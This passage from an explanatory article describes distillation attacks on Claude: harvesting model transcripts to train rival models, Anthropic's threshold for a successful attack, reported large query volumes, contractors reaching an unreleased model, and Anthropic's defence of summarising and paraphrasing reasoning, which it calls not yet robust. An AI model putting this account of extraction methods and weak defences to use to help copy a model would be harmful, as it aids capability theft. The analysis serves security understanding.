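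Limits on outgoing data can't stop attackers from collecting a model's answers to train another model, because the developer sells those answers. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they clearly improve another model at high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript has 20,000 tokens, 10,000 transcripts take up about 800 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. Some attempts are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that 151 million training queries went to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Qwen models. If the answers helped to train Qwen, some of Claude's abilities have reached a model that members of The Gentlemen recommended for criminal use.

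A distilled model imitates the original and may do worse on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. The attacker also needs computing power to train it, which a thief who has the weights does not need. But distillation requires access only to the service, not to the weights. Mowshowitz describes how contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The company reviewed the logs for biological weapons risk and judged it low, but Mowshowitz says his main worry would be distillation.

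Anthropic's main defence is to hide part of how its models work through a problem. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what the main model writes between steps. The company tested this by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of the August report, the full set of defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The defences also make the model harder for honest users to check, because users see less of what it is doing.

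Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it closes the other ways of copying a model. If some open-weight developers now keep up partly through distillation, better defences against it would also widen the three-month gap, so a stolen model would stay ahead for longer.
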